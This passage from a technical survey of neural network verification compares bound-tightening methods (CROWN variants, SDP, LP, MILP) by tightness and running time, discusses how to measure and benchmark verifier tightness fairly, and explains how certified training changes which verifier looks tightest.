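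The cost of a tight bound also depends on how the verifier computes it. Zhou and colleagues replaced their GPU procedure for complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and stopped it after ten iterations. Each round took 2.47 seconds instead of 0.0028, with similar accuracy. A tightening step that is too slow with a general solver can therefore be practical on a GPU.

In their 2026 experiments, Chiu and colleagues put the affine-image SDP-CROWN bound into the branch-and-bound framework of α,β-CROWN and changed only the bound computation. With 150 seconds per instance for both versions, the new bound certified 10 to 94 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on each of the 14 networks. To keep each subproblem fast, the verifier computes the most time-consuming part of the bound once, before splitting, and reuses it throughout.

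A single tight bound doesn't always beat splitting. The older SDP-CROWN, without splitting, certified fewer images than β-CROWN on two of the 14 networks, although β-CROWN took about 25 times as long on one of them, the MNIST MLP. All 14 tests also used Euclidean perturbations, for which β-CROWN's box-based relaxation is particularly loose.

### Tightening limits before an exact solve

The same choice arises before a MILP solver starts, since the program needs limits on every pre-activation. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared three ways of computing these limits on fully connected MNIST networks:

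- MILP limits come from an exact program for each neuron, with up to an hour per limit.
- LP limits come from the linear relaxation of the same programs.
- Naive limits come from a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same range, which is even looser than interval arithmetic.

The LP limits took much less time to compute and were usually close to the MILP ones. The gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP limit was twice the MILP limit.

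Badilla and colleagues then used each set of limits in Gurobi to solve ten final verification problems per architecture, with an hour for each problem. The MILP limits let Gurobi solve the most problems to optimality. But the LP limits did better overall when the count included problems solved to within 1 percent of the optimum, and they were ahead on the network with two layers of 800 neurons. Even the naive limits worked well on shallow networks, while the MILP limits were best on the deepest ones.

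Badilla and colleagues did not count the tightening time against the hour, so it is surprising that looser limits ever helped. Tighter limits can only shrink the relaxation from which the solver starts, but they can change the order in which it splits the problem. With ten problems per architecture, a few lucky searches could have decided the ranking. Total time is a stronger argument for LP limits, since counting the tightening would have put the MILP limits at a further disadvantage. Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive limits in the first layers, LP limits in the middle and MILP limits in the deepest layers, but they did not test this.

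### Tightness against time

A ranking by tightness alone puts the slowest method first even if it certifies only one more image than the others. A frontier also accounts for time, so a method is on it if no other method in the comparison certifies at least as much in less time. The table uses the 2025 results of Chiu and colleagues for the MNIST MLP, where LP-All solves a triangle program for every bound and BM-Full solves a full SDP.

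| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time | On the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipNaive | 29% | 0.02 s in total | yes |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 s | no |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s | yes |
| LP-All | 9% | 75 s | no |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 s | yes |
| BICCOS | 38% | 198 s | no |
| β-CROWN | 36% | 302 s | no |
| BM-Full | 53% | 0.3 h | yes |

LP-All is provably at least as tight as α-CROWN, and it certified six times as many images. Neither is a good choice on this network, because LipNaive certified more images than either did, almost instantly. Among the other methods, SDP-CROWN is the best choice with ten seconds per image, and GCP-CROWN is the best with five minutes. BM-Full needs about 18 minutes, and the later attack results cast doubt on its 53 percent figure.

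A frontier also shows how much extra time each improvement takes. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces DeepMIP, which uses mixed-integer programs to reduce the errors that back-substitution accumulates. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, α-CROWN solved 207 properties with a reported time of 38 seconds, PRIMA 504 with 123 seconds and DeepMIP 581 with 302 seconds. PRIMA thus solved 297 more properties than α-CROWN and took 85 seconds longer, while DeepMIP solved 77 more than PRIMA and took another 179 seconds. With six layers of 200 neurons, DeepMIP solved only 57 more properties than PRIMA and took 579 seconds longer.

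The methods that offer the best tradeoff between tightness and running time vary with the network, the hardware and the available software. In the 2026 tests on the same MNIST MLP, affine-image SDP-CROWN certified more images than BICCOS and β-CROWN in less than a twentieth of the time.

A user can also combine methods by running the fastest one first and a slower one only on the images the first fails to certify. On the MLP, running LipNaive first would leave 71 percent of the images for BM-Full. If BM-Full takes equally long on every image, this would reduce the average time by 29 percent without losing any proofs.

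## How to measure tightness fairly

Certified accuracy at one perturbation size is only one measure of tightness. The same verifiers can rank differently under another measure, even when every reported number is correct.

Suppose two verifiers bound the margins of three inputs. Verifier A returns 0.1, −5 and −5, and verifier B returns −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. A proves one input robust and B proves none, so A has the higher certified accuracy. But A's mean bound is −3.3 and B's is about −0.17. If a slightly smaller ε raised every bound by 0.3, B would certify all three inputs and A would still certify only one.

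The table lists the common measures. In the formulas, mᵢ(ε) is a verifier's lower bound on the smallest margin of input i over all wrong classes, and n is the number of test inputs.

| Measure | Formula | What it does not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified accuracy at ε | share of inputs with mᵢ(ε) > 0 | how close the failed proofs were |
| Area under the certified accuracy curve (CR-AUC) | area from ε = 0 to a chosen limit E | at which ε the verifiers differ |
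| Mean certified radius | (1/n) Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ is the largest ε with mᵢ(ε) > 0 | how the radii vary between inputs |
| Mean margin bound | (1/n) Σ mᵢ(ε) | how many proofs succeed |
| Share of the gap closed | (b − a)/(t − a), for an old bound a, a new bound b and a reference value t | how large the gap was |
| Relative output width | computed width / reference width | which end of the range is loose |
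| Unstable neurons | number of neurons with l < 0 < u | how much each one loosens the final bound |

### Counting proofs

Certified accuracy is the closest of these to what a user wants, but it depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0 the ball is a single point, so every verifier gives the exact answer, and at a large enough ε no verifier proves anything. Verifiers therefore differ only at intermediate values of ε. The table shows this pattern in certified accuracies calculated from Salman and colleagues' error bounds for a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

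| ε | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97.95% | 97.95% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 8.7 |
| 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 1.4 |

A test at ε = 0.05 alone would suggest that solving a linear program for every neuron barely helps, if the gain is measured as the absolute difference in certified images. Measured as a ratio, the gain is larger at ε = 0.05, where LP-ALL certifies 3.4 times as many images as LP-GREEDY, than at ε = 0.02, where it certifies only 1.1 times as many.

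CR-AUC combines the certified accuracy at many values of ε. Jovanović and colleagues test 100 values and calculate the area with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the certified accuracy at each pair of neighbouring values, multiplies by the distance between them, and adds up the results. They stop at E = 0.07 for normally trained networks, and at 0.15 or 0.4 for networks trained against attacks. With accuracy in percent, the largest possible areas are therefore 7, 15 and 40, which is one reason to compare CR-AUC only between verifiers on the same network, as they do.

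If a verifier that succeeds at some ε also succeeds at every smaller one, CR-AUC equals the mean certified radius, with radii above E counted as E. This is because each input raises the curve by 1/n from ε = 0 up to its radius. Two verifiers can therefore score the same on both measures but certify different numbers of inputs at a given ε. For example, a verifier with radii of 0.1 and 0.1 on two inputs has the same mean as one with radii of 0.2 and 0, but it certifies more inputs at ε = 0.05 and fewer at ε = 0.15.

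Wu and colleagues measure precision by the largest certified radius. A binary search finds it by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval, then keeping the upper half if the proof succeeds and the lower half if it fails. About seven tests locate the radius as precisely as testing 100 evenly spaced values of ε. Each test needs new intermediate bounds because the input set has changed.

For an incomplete verifier, the search finds the largest radius the method can prove, which may be far below the true radius. A complete verifier can also return counterexamples, which give upper bounds on the true radius. The search in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps both a lower and an upper bound, and stops when they are close enough or time runs out. A timeout on one query is not evidence for either bound.

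Binary search also assumes that success at one radius implies success at every smaller one, but this can fail for CROWN. Let x lie within ε of 0, let a₁ = max(x, 0) and a₂ = max(1 − a₁, 0), and let the margin be a₂ + 0.5. The true margin is never below 0.5. If interval arithmetic is used to bound the hidden neurons' inputs, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − ε up to ε = 2. Above ε = 2, CROWN switches the second neuron's lower line to a₂ ≥ 0, and the bound rises to 0.5. CROWN therefore certifies every ε below 1.5, none from 1.5 to 2, and every ε above 2. A search between 0 and 3 ends just below 1.5, while a search between 0 and 5 succeeds at 2.5 and continues up to 5. The larger answer is valid because a proof for a ball covers every smaller ball.

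### Measuring the bounds themselves

The mean margin bound uses information from failed proofs, but its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Mean bounds can therefore be compared only on the same network. A few inputs with very negative bounds can also dominate the mean.

The share of the gap closed is a relative measure, so it doesn't show whether a bound is high enough to prove the property. In the running example, the true margin for y ≤ 2.5 is 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.5 and the basic SDP gives 0.086, so the SDP closes 59 percent of the gap between the triangle bound and the true margin, and it proves the property. For y ≤ 2.3, all three values drop by 0.2. The SDP still closes 59 percent of the gap, but its bound is negative and the proof fails. The share can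 also be high when the original gap is too small to matter.

The width of the output range is a common measure in control problems, where the output is a physical quantity. It includes looseness at both ends, although a proof may need only one bound. For y in the running example, interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] and CROWN with the lower lines a ≥ z gives [−2, 3]. The interval result is narrower, but only CROWN proves y ≤ 3.5. A loose range can also still be enough for a proof. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an output's true range is [0.127, 0.392] and the computed range is [0.039, 0.495]. The computed range is 72 percent wider than the true one, but the verifier still proves that the class cannot change.

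Counting unstable neurons measures only the intermediate bounds. A neuron with limits [−0.01, 1] and one with limits [−5, 5] each count once, although the largest gap between the chord and the ReLU is about 0.01 for the first and 2.5 for the second. In the running example, every method has the same two unstable neurons, yet the upper bounds on y range from 2 to 4. The count is more useful for predicting how much work branch and bound may need, since each unstable neuron is a possible split.

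### Errors in the reference value

Several of these measures need the true answer, which is usually unknown. Using PGD's result instead can make the gap look too large, and the share of the gap that a better verifier closes look too small, because PGD can miss the worst input.

The measured tightness of a verifier can depend heavily on whether its bound is compared with the exact robust error or with the error PGD finds. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the network LPD-MLP-B has an exact robust error of 36.33 percent at ε = 0.2, computed by MILP. LP-GREEDY gives an upper bound of 41.67 percent and LP-ALL gives 37.50 percent, so LP-ALL closes 78 percent of the gap between the LP-GREEDY bound and the exact error. PGD finds an error of 33.85 percent. If that value replaces the exact error, LP-ALL closes 53 percent of the gap.

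A MILP solver that runs out of time gives only a range for the margin, with its best solution so far as the upper limit and its proven bound as the lower limit. Any measure that uses this result is then also a range. For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.05, MILP places the robust error between 6.11 and 11.38 percent, while LP-GREEDY gives 33.09 percent and LP-ALL 23.29 percent. LP-ALL therefore closes between 36 and 45 percent of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact robust error. Using only the inputs on which MILP finished would give a single number, but those inputs are probably the easier ones.

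Sampling has the opposite effect on output ranges, because the sampled outputs lie within the true range and usually don't span all of it. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, divide the computed width by the width of the sampled outputs, adding the widths when there are several outputs. In most experiments, they use 800 random samples per input set, plus the corners of the input box. They note that the result is an upper bound on the true ratio.

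The error can be large when there are many inputs. Above 12 inputs, Fingerhut and colleagues test only two corners, where the inputs are either all at their minimum or all at their maximum. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₁₀₀ has a range of [−100, 100] when all inputs are between −1 and 1. Both corners give 0, and 800 random samples typically reach only about 18 in either direction. An exact enclosure would then have a ratio of about 5.5 instead of 1.

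With 100 inputs, they report a ratio of 1.17 for their own architecture and 360 for zonotopes on an ordinary network. Because the networks differ, sampling may understate one range more than the other, though probably not by enough to explain a difference this large. In the appendix, they also mark the zonotope result because at least one of the ordinary networks predicted poorly, and they rule out using marked results to compare methods. They nevertheless use this result in the main text to show an advantage.

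### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

A benchmark usually reports one number for many inputs. Suppose the true output widths on two input sets are 0.1 and 10. Two methods compute these widths:

| | First set | Second set | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True width | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Method A | 0.3 | 10.1 | 2.01 | 1.03 |
| Method B | 0.11 | 15 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

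Method B scores better on the average of the ratios, but method A scores better on the ratio of the averages. Averaging the ratios gives both sets equal weight, so A's threefold error on the narrow output counts heavily even though it amounts to only 0.2. Dividing the averages gives more weight to wide outputs, so that error barely affects the result.

For each trained network, Fingerhut and colleagues average the computed widths and the sampled widths over all input sets, then take the ratio of the two averages. They explain that this keeps input sets with narrow outputs from dominating. It is a reasonable choice when an error of 0.2 has the same consequence everywhere, but a poor one if narrow outputs are the ones that need precise bounds. Publishing the results for each input lets readers check whether the ranking depends on this way of averaging.

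### What to keep equal

Verifiers that use different intermediate bounds can produce different final bounds even if their final relaxations are equally tight. Giving every verifier the same intermediate bounds isolates the effect of the final relaxation, but it also removes the benefit of methods that tighten the intermediate bounds. A fair study therefore needs a second comparison in which each verifier computes its own intermediate bounds.

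The verifiers also need the same encoding of the property. Suppose the correct class has the score y + 0.5 and the other class has the score y, where y is the output of the running example. If a verifier bounds the difference directly, y cancels and the lower bound is 0.5. Bounding the two scores separately with the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. Fingerhut and colleagues faced this problem because their architecture subtracts one subnetwork's output from another's. They added the subtraction as a final layer so that every method bounded the difference.

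Comparing the tightness of verifiers often requires converting networks from one software package to another. Fingerhut and colleagues compared each converted network's outputs with the original's on 512 inputs. They also checked that interval arithmetic gave the same bounds in both packages, to within about one part in a million.

Two verifiers that run for the same time can use different amounts of computing if one uses a GPU and the other a few processor cores. One solution is to give each the same budget for renting hardware. Software also affects running time. For the architecture of Fingerhut and colleagues, interval arithmetic gives exactly the same bounds as their method, which uses two forward passes, but it took about ten times as long in the same package. They say that their measurements do not separate the package's overhead from the time spent computing the bounds, so they compare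 times only within one package, after a warm-up run.

Start-up time can hide differences on easy problems. In the running times from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN took 7.6 to 8.0 seconds on each of 12 consecutive ACAS Xu instances, and the verifier nnenum took 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. Each verifier's times vary so little that it probably spent most of them loading the software, so we can't learn much about the bounds from these times.

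Tuning can change both speed and tightness, so a comparison depends on the settings used. Shmuel and Katz ran partial multi-neuron relaxation with at most one round of tightening and with at most ten. Raising the limit to ten increased the number of solved queries from 298 to 301, about 1 percent, and the running time from 451 to 619 seconds, about 37 percent. Settings also matter for α-CROWN, whose running time is roughly proportional to its number of gradient steps. Fingerhut and colleagues used 20 steps, so their finding that α-CROWN took up to 20,600 times as long as their method holds only for that setting.

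Implementation effort is harder to equalize. Salman and colleagues found that their linear programs took longer to solve on robustly trained networks than on normally trained ones, although MILP is faster on the robustly trained ones. They suggest this is because their code, unlike the MILP code, did not simplify stable neurons.

Time limits can differ even within one study. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gave its verifier 300 seconds per query on some benchmarks and 60 on others. An input that times out should count as unproven and stay in the total. Otherwise, on the same 100 inputs, a verifier that finishes 50 easy ones and proves them all scores 100 percent, while one that finishes 90 and proves 60 scores 67 percent.

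Leaving out timeouts distorts results less when they are rare. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check parts of networks, reports robustness only for the cases its verifier decided, and gives timeout rates of 1 to 5 percent in the main experiments. If 5 percent of cases time out and 90 percent of the others are robust, the robust share of all cases lies between 85.5 and 90.5 percent. If half the cases time out, the range widens to 45 to 95 percent.

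Verifiers can fail to settle a problem for reasons other than running out of time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave a set of program verifiers 900 seconds per problem. More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many of the tools rejected a large number of problems. More time would help only with the timeouts. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) estimates what makes each problem hard, so that developers can tell whether to address a timeout with tighter relaxations or better branching.

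Results also depend on which images are tested and counted. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a verifier proves 450 of them robust, the verified rate is 45 percent of all images or 50 percent of the correctly classified ones. Small samples add random error. With a true rate of 50 percent, the rate measured on 100 random images can easily be off by 10 points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 images. Testing both verifiers on the same images reduces this error in the comparison, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their rates.

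Tightness also varies between trained networks. Fingerhut and colleagues report that, at eight layers, their enclosures are 5.1 percent wider than α-CROWN's, averaged over five training runs. The standard deviation of their own ratio, 0.08, is larger than the difference. Since both methods bounded the same five networks, the difference on each network would be more informative.

Finally, a bound has to be sound to count as tight. Rounding errors or a solver that stops early can turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. In the floating-point study, the tools returned almost all of their incorrect verdicts within the first few seconds, so if answers aren't checked, these errors could improve a tool's ranking on both speed and number of proofs. Other methods are probabilistic by design. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*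 (2025) estimates intermediate bounds from samples, so its bounds hold only with some probability. It reports the mean certified ε, but a larger ε than CROWN's does not mean a tighter proof.

### A protocol

The following steps compare two or more verifiers on one network.

1. Choose the property and draw the test inputs at random before running any verifier. Set aside some other inputs for tuning. Check that every software package computes the same outputs for the network.
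2. Use the tuning inputs to choose at least five values of ε. At the smallest, the weakest verifier should certify almost every correctly classified input, and at the largest, the strongest should certify almost none. Tune every verifier on these inputs for the same amount of time.
3. Run a strong attack on every test input at every ε. If the network is small enough, also run MILP, and keep both of its limits when it times out.
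4. Compute one set of intermediate bounds for each input and ε. Give it to every verifier and compare the final margin bounds.
5. Run each verifier again with its own intermediate bounds, on the same machine or with the same budget, and with the same time limit.
6. For every run, save the margin bound, the time and the outcome. Record separately whether the verifier found a proof, found a counterexample, returned a bound that was too loose, timed out, ran out of memory or rejected the problem.
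7. Investigate any proof that an attack contradicts. Recompute positive bounds that are smaller than the solver's tolerance, using rounding that keeps them sound.
8. Plot certified accuracy against ε, with all test inputs in the denominator, and give the running times. For each pair of verifiers, report how many inputs only one of them certified and the median difference between their margin bounds. Publish the results for every input.

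## How training changes which verifier looks tightest

Even a fair comparison of verifiers on one network may rank them wrongly for another, because training affects how tight each bound is. CROWN certifies much more than interval arithmetic on normally trained networks. But on one MNIST network trained with interval bounds, interval arithmetic certifies 87 percent of the images and CROWN only 47 percent.

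### What training against a bound does

Unlike normal and adversarial training, certified training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss computed from a verifier's worst-case bounds on the differences between class scores.

A change in the weights can improve a bound by making the network more robust or by making the bound less loose. The running example shows the second effect on its own if x₂ gets an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

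y = max(x₁ + wx₂, 0) + max(x₁ − wx₂, 0).

The original network has w = 1. The true maximum of y is 2 for every w, so y ≤ 2.5 always holds. But the interval bound is 2 + 2w and CROWN's is 2 + w.

| w | True maximum | CROWN | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Training against CROWN's bound can stop at w = 0.5, where CROWN proves the property and the interval bound doesn't. Training against the interval bound has to continue to w = 0.25. Both bounds are exact at w = 0, but the network then ignores x₂, which makes it less accurate if x₂ carries information about the class.

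Intervals can even become the tightest of the fast methods. At w = 0, they give the exact range of y, [0, 2]. The zonotope gives [−1, 2], and CROWN gives [−2, 2] if it uses the lower lines a ≥ z.

Training also changes the number of unstable neurons. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated this number by sampling 50 perturbations of each input and counting the neurons that changed phase. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with intervals had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, an adversarial method. Sampling gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. The two counts were very close on certifiably trained networks, so interval arithmetic counts few stable neurons as unstable in those networks.

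### How close interval bounds come to exact

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines propagation tightness, τ, as the true width of a network's output range divided by the width that interval arithmetic computes. The computed interval is exact at τ = 1 and 100 times as wide as the true range at τ = 0.01.

The ratio is easy to compute for a network without ReLUs. If the weight matrices are W₁ to W_L and every input can move by ε, the two radii are

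true: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, interval: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The true radius multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval arithmetic removes the signs first. In the running example, when both neurons are active, y = 2x₁ and the true radius is 2ε. The interval radius is (2 + 2w)ε, so τ = 1/(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

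For two weight matrices, intervals are exact if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output have weight products of the same sign. The paths from x₂ to y have products w and −w, so they violate this condition unless w = 0. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the condition lets us freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall linear map, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

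Random initial weights are far from meeting this condition. With two layers and a hidden width of 500, the expected true radius is 0.056 times the expected interval radius. The ratio falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth.

Mao and colleagues prove that interval training raises τ under strong assumptions. Their theorem covers only the extra loss from the perturbations, which is the interval loss minus the loss on unperturbed inputs. To a first approximation, a small enough gradient step on this extra loss cannot lower τ. The proof assumes a linear network in which τ is the same for every input and output, and in which changing the weights affects the true radii much less than the interval radii. The theorem leaves out the loss on unperturbed inputs, and training on that loss may lower τ again.

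For ReLU networks, τ is calculated for a tiny box around each input, in which no neuron switches between active and inactive. On a small MNIST network, the average error of this local value relative to an exact MILP calculation was at most 0.5 percent up to ε = 0.05 and 2.2 percent at ε = 0.1, so it is a good approximation on that network.

The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that does not use interval bounds. IBP-R combines adversarial training with a weak interval penalty, and SABR applies intervals only to a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

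| Training | τ at 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

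At 2/255, interval bounds are about 1,000 times too wide on the PGD-trained network and about 25 percent too wide on the interval-trained one. At 8/255, they are only 2 percent too wide on the interval-trained network, so a tighter relaxation can hardly improve them.

A network can have high certified accuracy even when its interval bounds are loose. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table, although intervals are about 30 times too wide on its network, so its proofs have to come from a stronger verifier. SABR shows the same tradeoff more directly because its box can be shrunk from the full perturbation range (ordinary interval training) to a single point (adversarial training). On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, both accuracy and certified accuracy improved as the box shrank, until its side was 0.4 times the full size and τ had fallen below 0.5.

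### The same verifiers on differently trained networks

Adversarial training increases CROWN's advantage over interval bounds. Jovanović and colleagues measured the area under the certified accuracy curve (CR-AUC) for one convolutional MNIST architecture after three kinds of training.

| Relaxation | Normal | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.94 |
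| hBox | 1.76 | 4.76 | 10.45 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 4.20 | 8.85 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 9.21 | 20.97 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 9.77 | 22.75 |

CROWN-IBP (R) is the hybrid introduced earlier, which uses intervals for the hidden layers. Only ratios within a column are comparable. CROWN's area is 4.6 times that of intervals after normal training, but 10.7 and 11.7 times after the two kinds of adversarial training.

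On the network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3, even CROWN certified only 11.9 percent of images at that radius, while 91 percent withstood the attack. Adversarially trained networks therefore leave a lot of room for tighter methods, and the semidefinite method of Dathathri and colleagues had its large advantage over linear relaxations on one such network.

Certified training can reverse the ranking of verifiers. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same architecture with each of five relaxations at ε = 0.3 and tested every network with all five. The CROWN and DeepZ column headings in their published table appear to be swapped, because the values agree with the paper's main results only if the headings are exchanged, as they are in the version below. All values are percentages of test images.

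| Trained with | Interval | hBox | Zonotope | CROWN | CROWN-IBP (R) | Limit from PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 86.8 | 86.8 | 12.4 | 46.7 | 64.9 | 89.7 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 73.4 | 87.9 |
| Zonotope | 0.4 | 25.8 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 60.9 | 87.0 |
| CROWN | 0 | 0.3 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 55.1 | 84.3 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0 | 0.2 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 75.4 | 84.5 |

Someone who tested only the interval-trained network would rank intervals first and the zonotope last, but on the CROWN-trained network, CROWN is best and intervals certify nothing. Both results are consistent with theory, because none of these three methods is always at least as tight as another. The only proven order among the verifiers is that hBox certifies at least as much as intervals, and this holds in every row.

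CROWN probably loses on the interval-trained network partly because of its intermediate bounds. Replacing them with interval bounds, as CROWN-IBP (R) does, raises the certified share from 46.7 to 64.9 percent. Running both intervals and CROWN and keeping the better final bound would certify at least 86.8 percent.

The reversal depends on the radius. On the interval-trained network for ε = 0.1, interval bounds certify 94.6 percent of images, and the weakest of the five relaxations certifies 92.3 percent.

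### Why training with a tighter bound can work worse

Training with the loosest relaxation often produces the best results, even though a tighter bound should be a better training target because it penalizes the network less for looseness in the verifier. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. The table compares each relaxation's tightness on the normally trained MNIST network with the certified robustness at ε = 0.3 of the network trained with that relaxation.

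| Relaxation | CR-AUC on the normally trained network | Certified after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The second column compares verifiers on one network. The third column compares five different networks, so it does not show that intervals are the tightest relaxation.

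The PGD results show that weak certification is not the whole explanation. The interval-trained network is robust on at least 86.8 percent of the images, while the CROWN-trained network is robust on at most 84.3 percent. Even an exact verifier would therefore certify more images for the interval-trained network. The same holds for the network trained with CROWN-IBP (R). The comparison with the hBox-trained network is unresolved, because its true robustness could be between 83.7 and 87.9 percent.

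#### A failure of optimization

Theorem 1 of the same paper states that if relaxation A dominates relaxation B, the highest certified robustness that any weights can achieve under A is at least as high as under B. The proof is that A certifies everything B certifies on the best weights for B, and the best weights for A do at least as well under A.

hBox dominates intervals, so perfect optimization with hBox could not give a worse result. The cross-test even identifies better weights. hBox certifies 86.8 percent on the interval-trained network but only 83.7 percent on the network trained with hBox itself, so training with hBox missed weights that were better by its own standard. Training with CROWN missed better weights too, since CROWN certifies 70.2 percent on its own network and 74.0 percent on the zonotope-trained one.

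"Optimization" has a broad meaning here. Training minimizes a smooth loss on the training images, but the theorem is about the share of images certified, so some of the shortfall may come from that difference.

#### Jumps in the loss

One proposed cause is discontinuity in the bounds. CROWN's bound jumps when it switches lower lines, and hBox's bound can jump when a neuron becomes stable. In the earlier example of two identical neurons with pre-activation x + 1, hBox gives the exact lower bound of 0 on their difference because both neurons are active. If the pre-activation is instead x + w, with w just below 1, both neurons are unstable and the bound drops to nearly −2.

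The gradient does not reflect such a jump, so a step that looks like an improvement can make the loss much worse. Interval bounds have no jumps, and zonotope bounds avoid them because the zonotope's two lines move together and meet the exact line as a neuron becomes stable.

The best evidence that jumps matter comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds. One version widened both ends of every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω. The others widened them by an amount that varied up to ω and jumped more often as a parameter F increased. The versions with jumps were therefore always at least as tight as the constant one. The table gives the mean certified robustness over four training runs.

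| ω | No jumps | F = 1 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

With ω = 2, the extra tightness helps more than a few jumps hurt. When jumps are frequent, training collapses even though the bound is tighter than the one without jumps.

#### Sensitivity to the weights

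The other proposed cause is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose a training step moves the first layer's weights by an amount δ. Interval and hBox bounds are then piecewise linear in δ. The zonotope and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), in which both the numerator and the denominator depend on δ. Adding such fractions for M neurons gives a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow by a factor of M, and later ReLUs raise the degree further. For a network with k weight layers of M neurons, the degree can reach

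2 · 3ᵏ⁻² · Mᵏ⁻¹.

With five layers of 100 neurons, this is 5.4 billion. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, which could explain why the zonotope does badly even though its bound is continuous.

The evidence for this cause is weaker. The formula gives a worst-case degree, and a polynomial of high degree can still be nearly straight if its coefficients are small. Jovanović and colleagues plot a case where gradient descent gets stuck with the zonotope but not with intervals, but they chose it from many small random networks because it illustrated the problem well. They also tried to make the zonotope less sensitive by fixing the slopes of its lines, but this change made the zonotope looser and introduced jumps, so the attempt did not isolate the effect of sensitivity.

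#### How general the paradox is

The paradox is clearest on convolutional networks at large radii. Ten interval training runs with different random seeds on the same convolutional architecture averaged 86.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so chance cannot explain a lead of more than ten points over CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, the best of ten interval runs scored 74.0 percent and CROWN-IBP (R) scored 70.5 percent, but the interval runs averaged 70.7 percent, so that lead may be due to chance. At ε = 0.1 on the same architecture, training with the zonotope gave 92.5 percent and with intervals 89.5 percent.

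A mixed schedule can also avoid much of the problem. The CROWN-IBP training method starts with the CROWN-IBP (R) loss and gradually changes to the interval loss. It reached 77.9 percent on the fully connected network and 86.6 percent on the convolutional one.

### How much stronger verifiers can add

On an interval-trained network, no other verifier, including α-CROWN and branch and bound, can improve on the interval result by more than the gap between it and the PGD result. The table shows this gap, calculated from the results of Jovanović and colleagues.

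| Interval-trained network | Certified by intervals | Withstands PGD | Most a better verifier could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST convolutional, ε = 0.1 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 0.4 points |
| MNIST convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 86.8% | 89.7% | 2.9 points |
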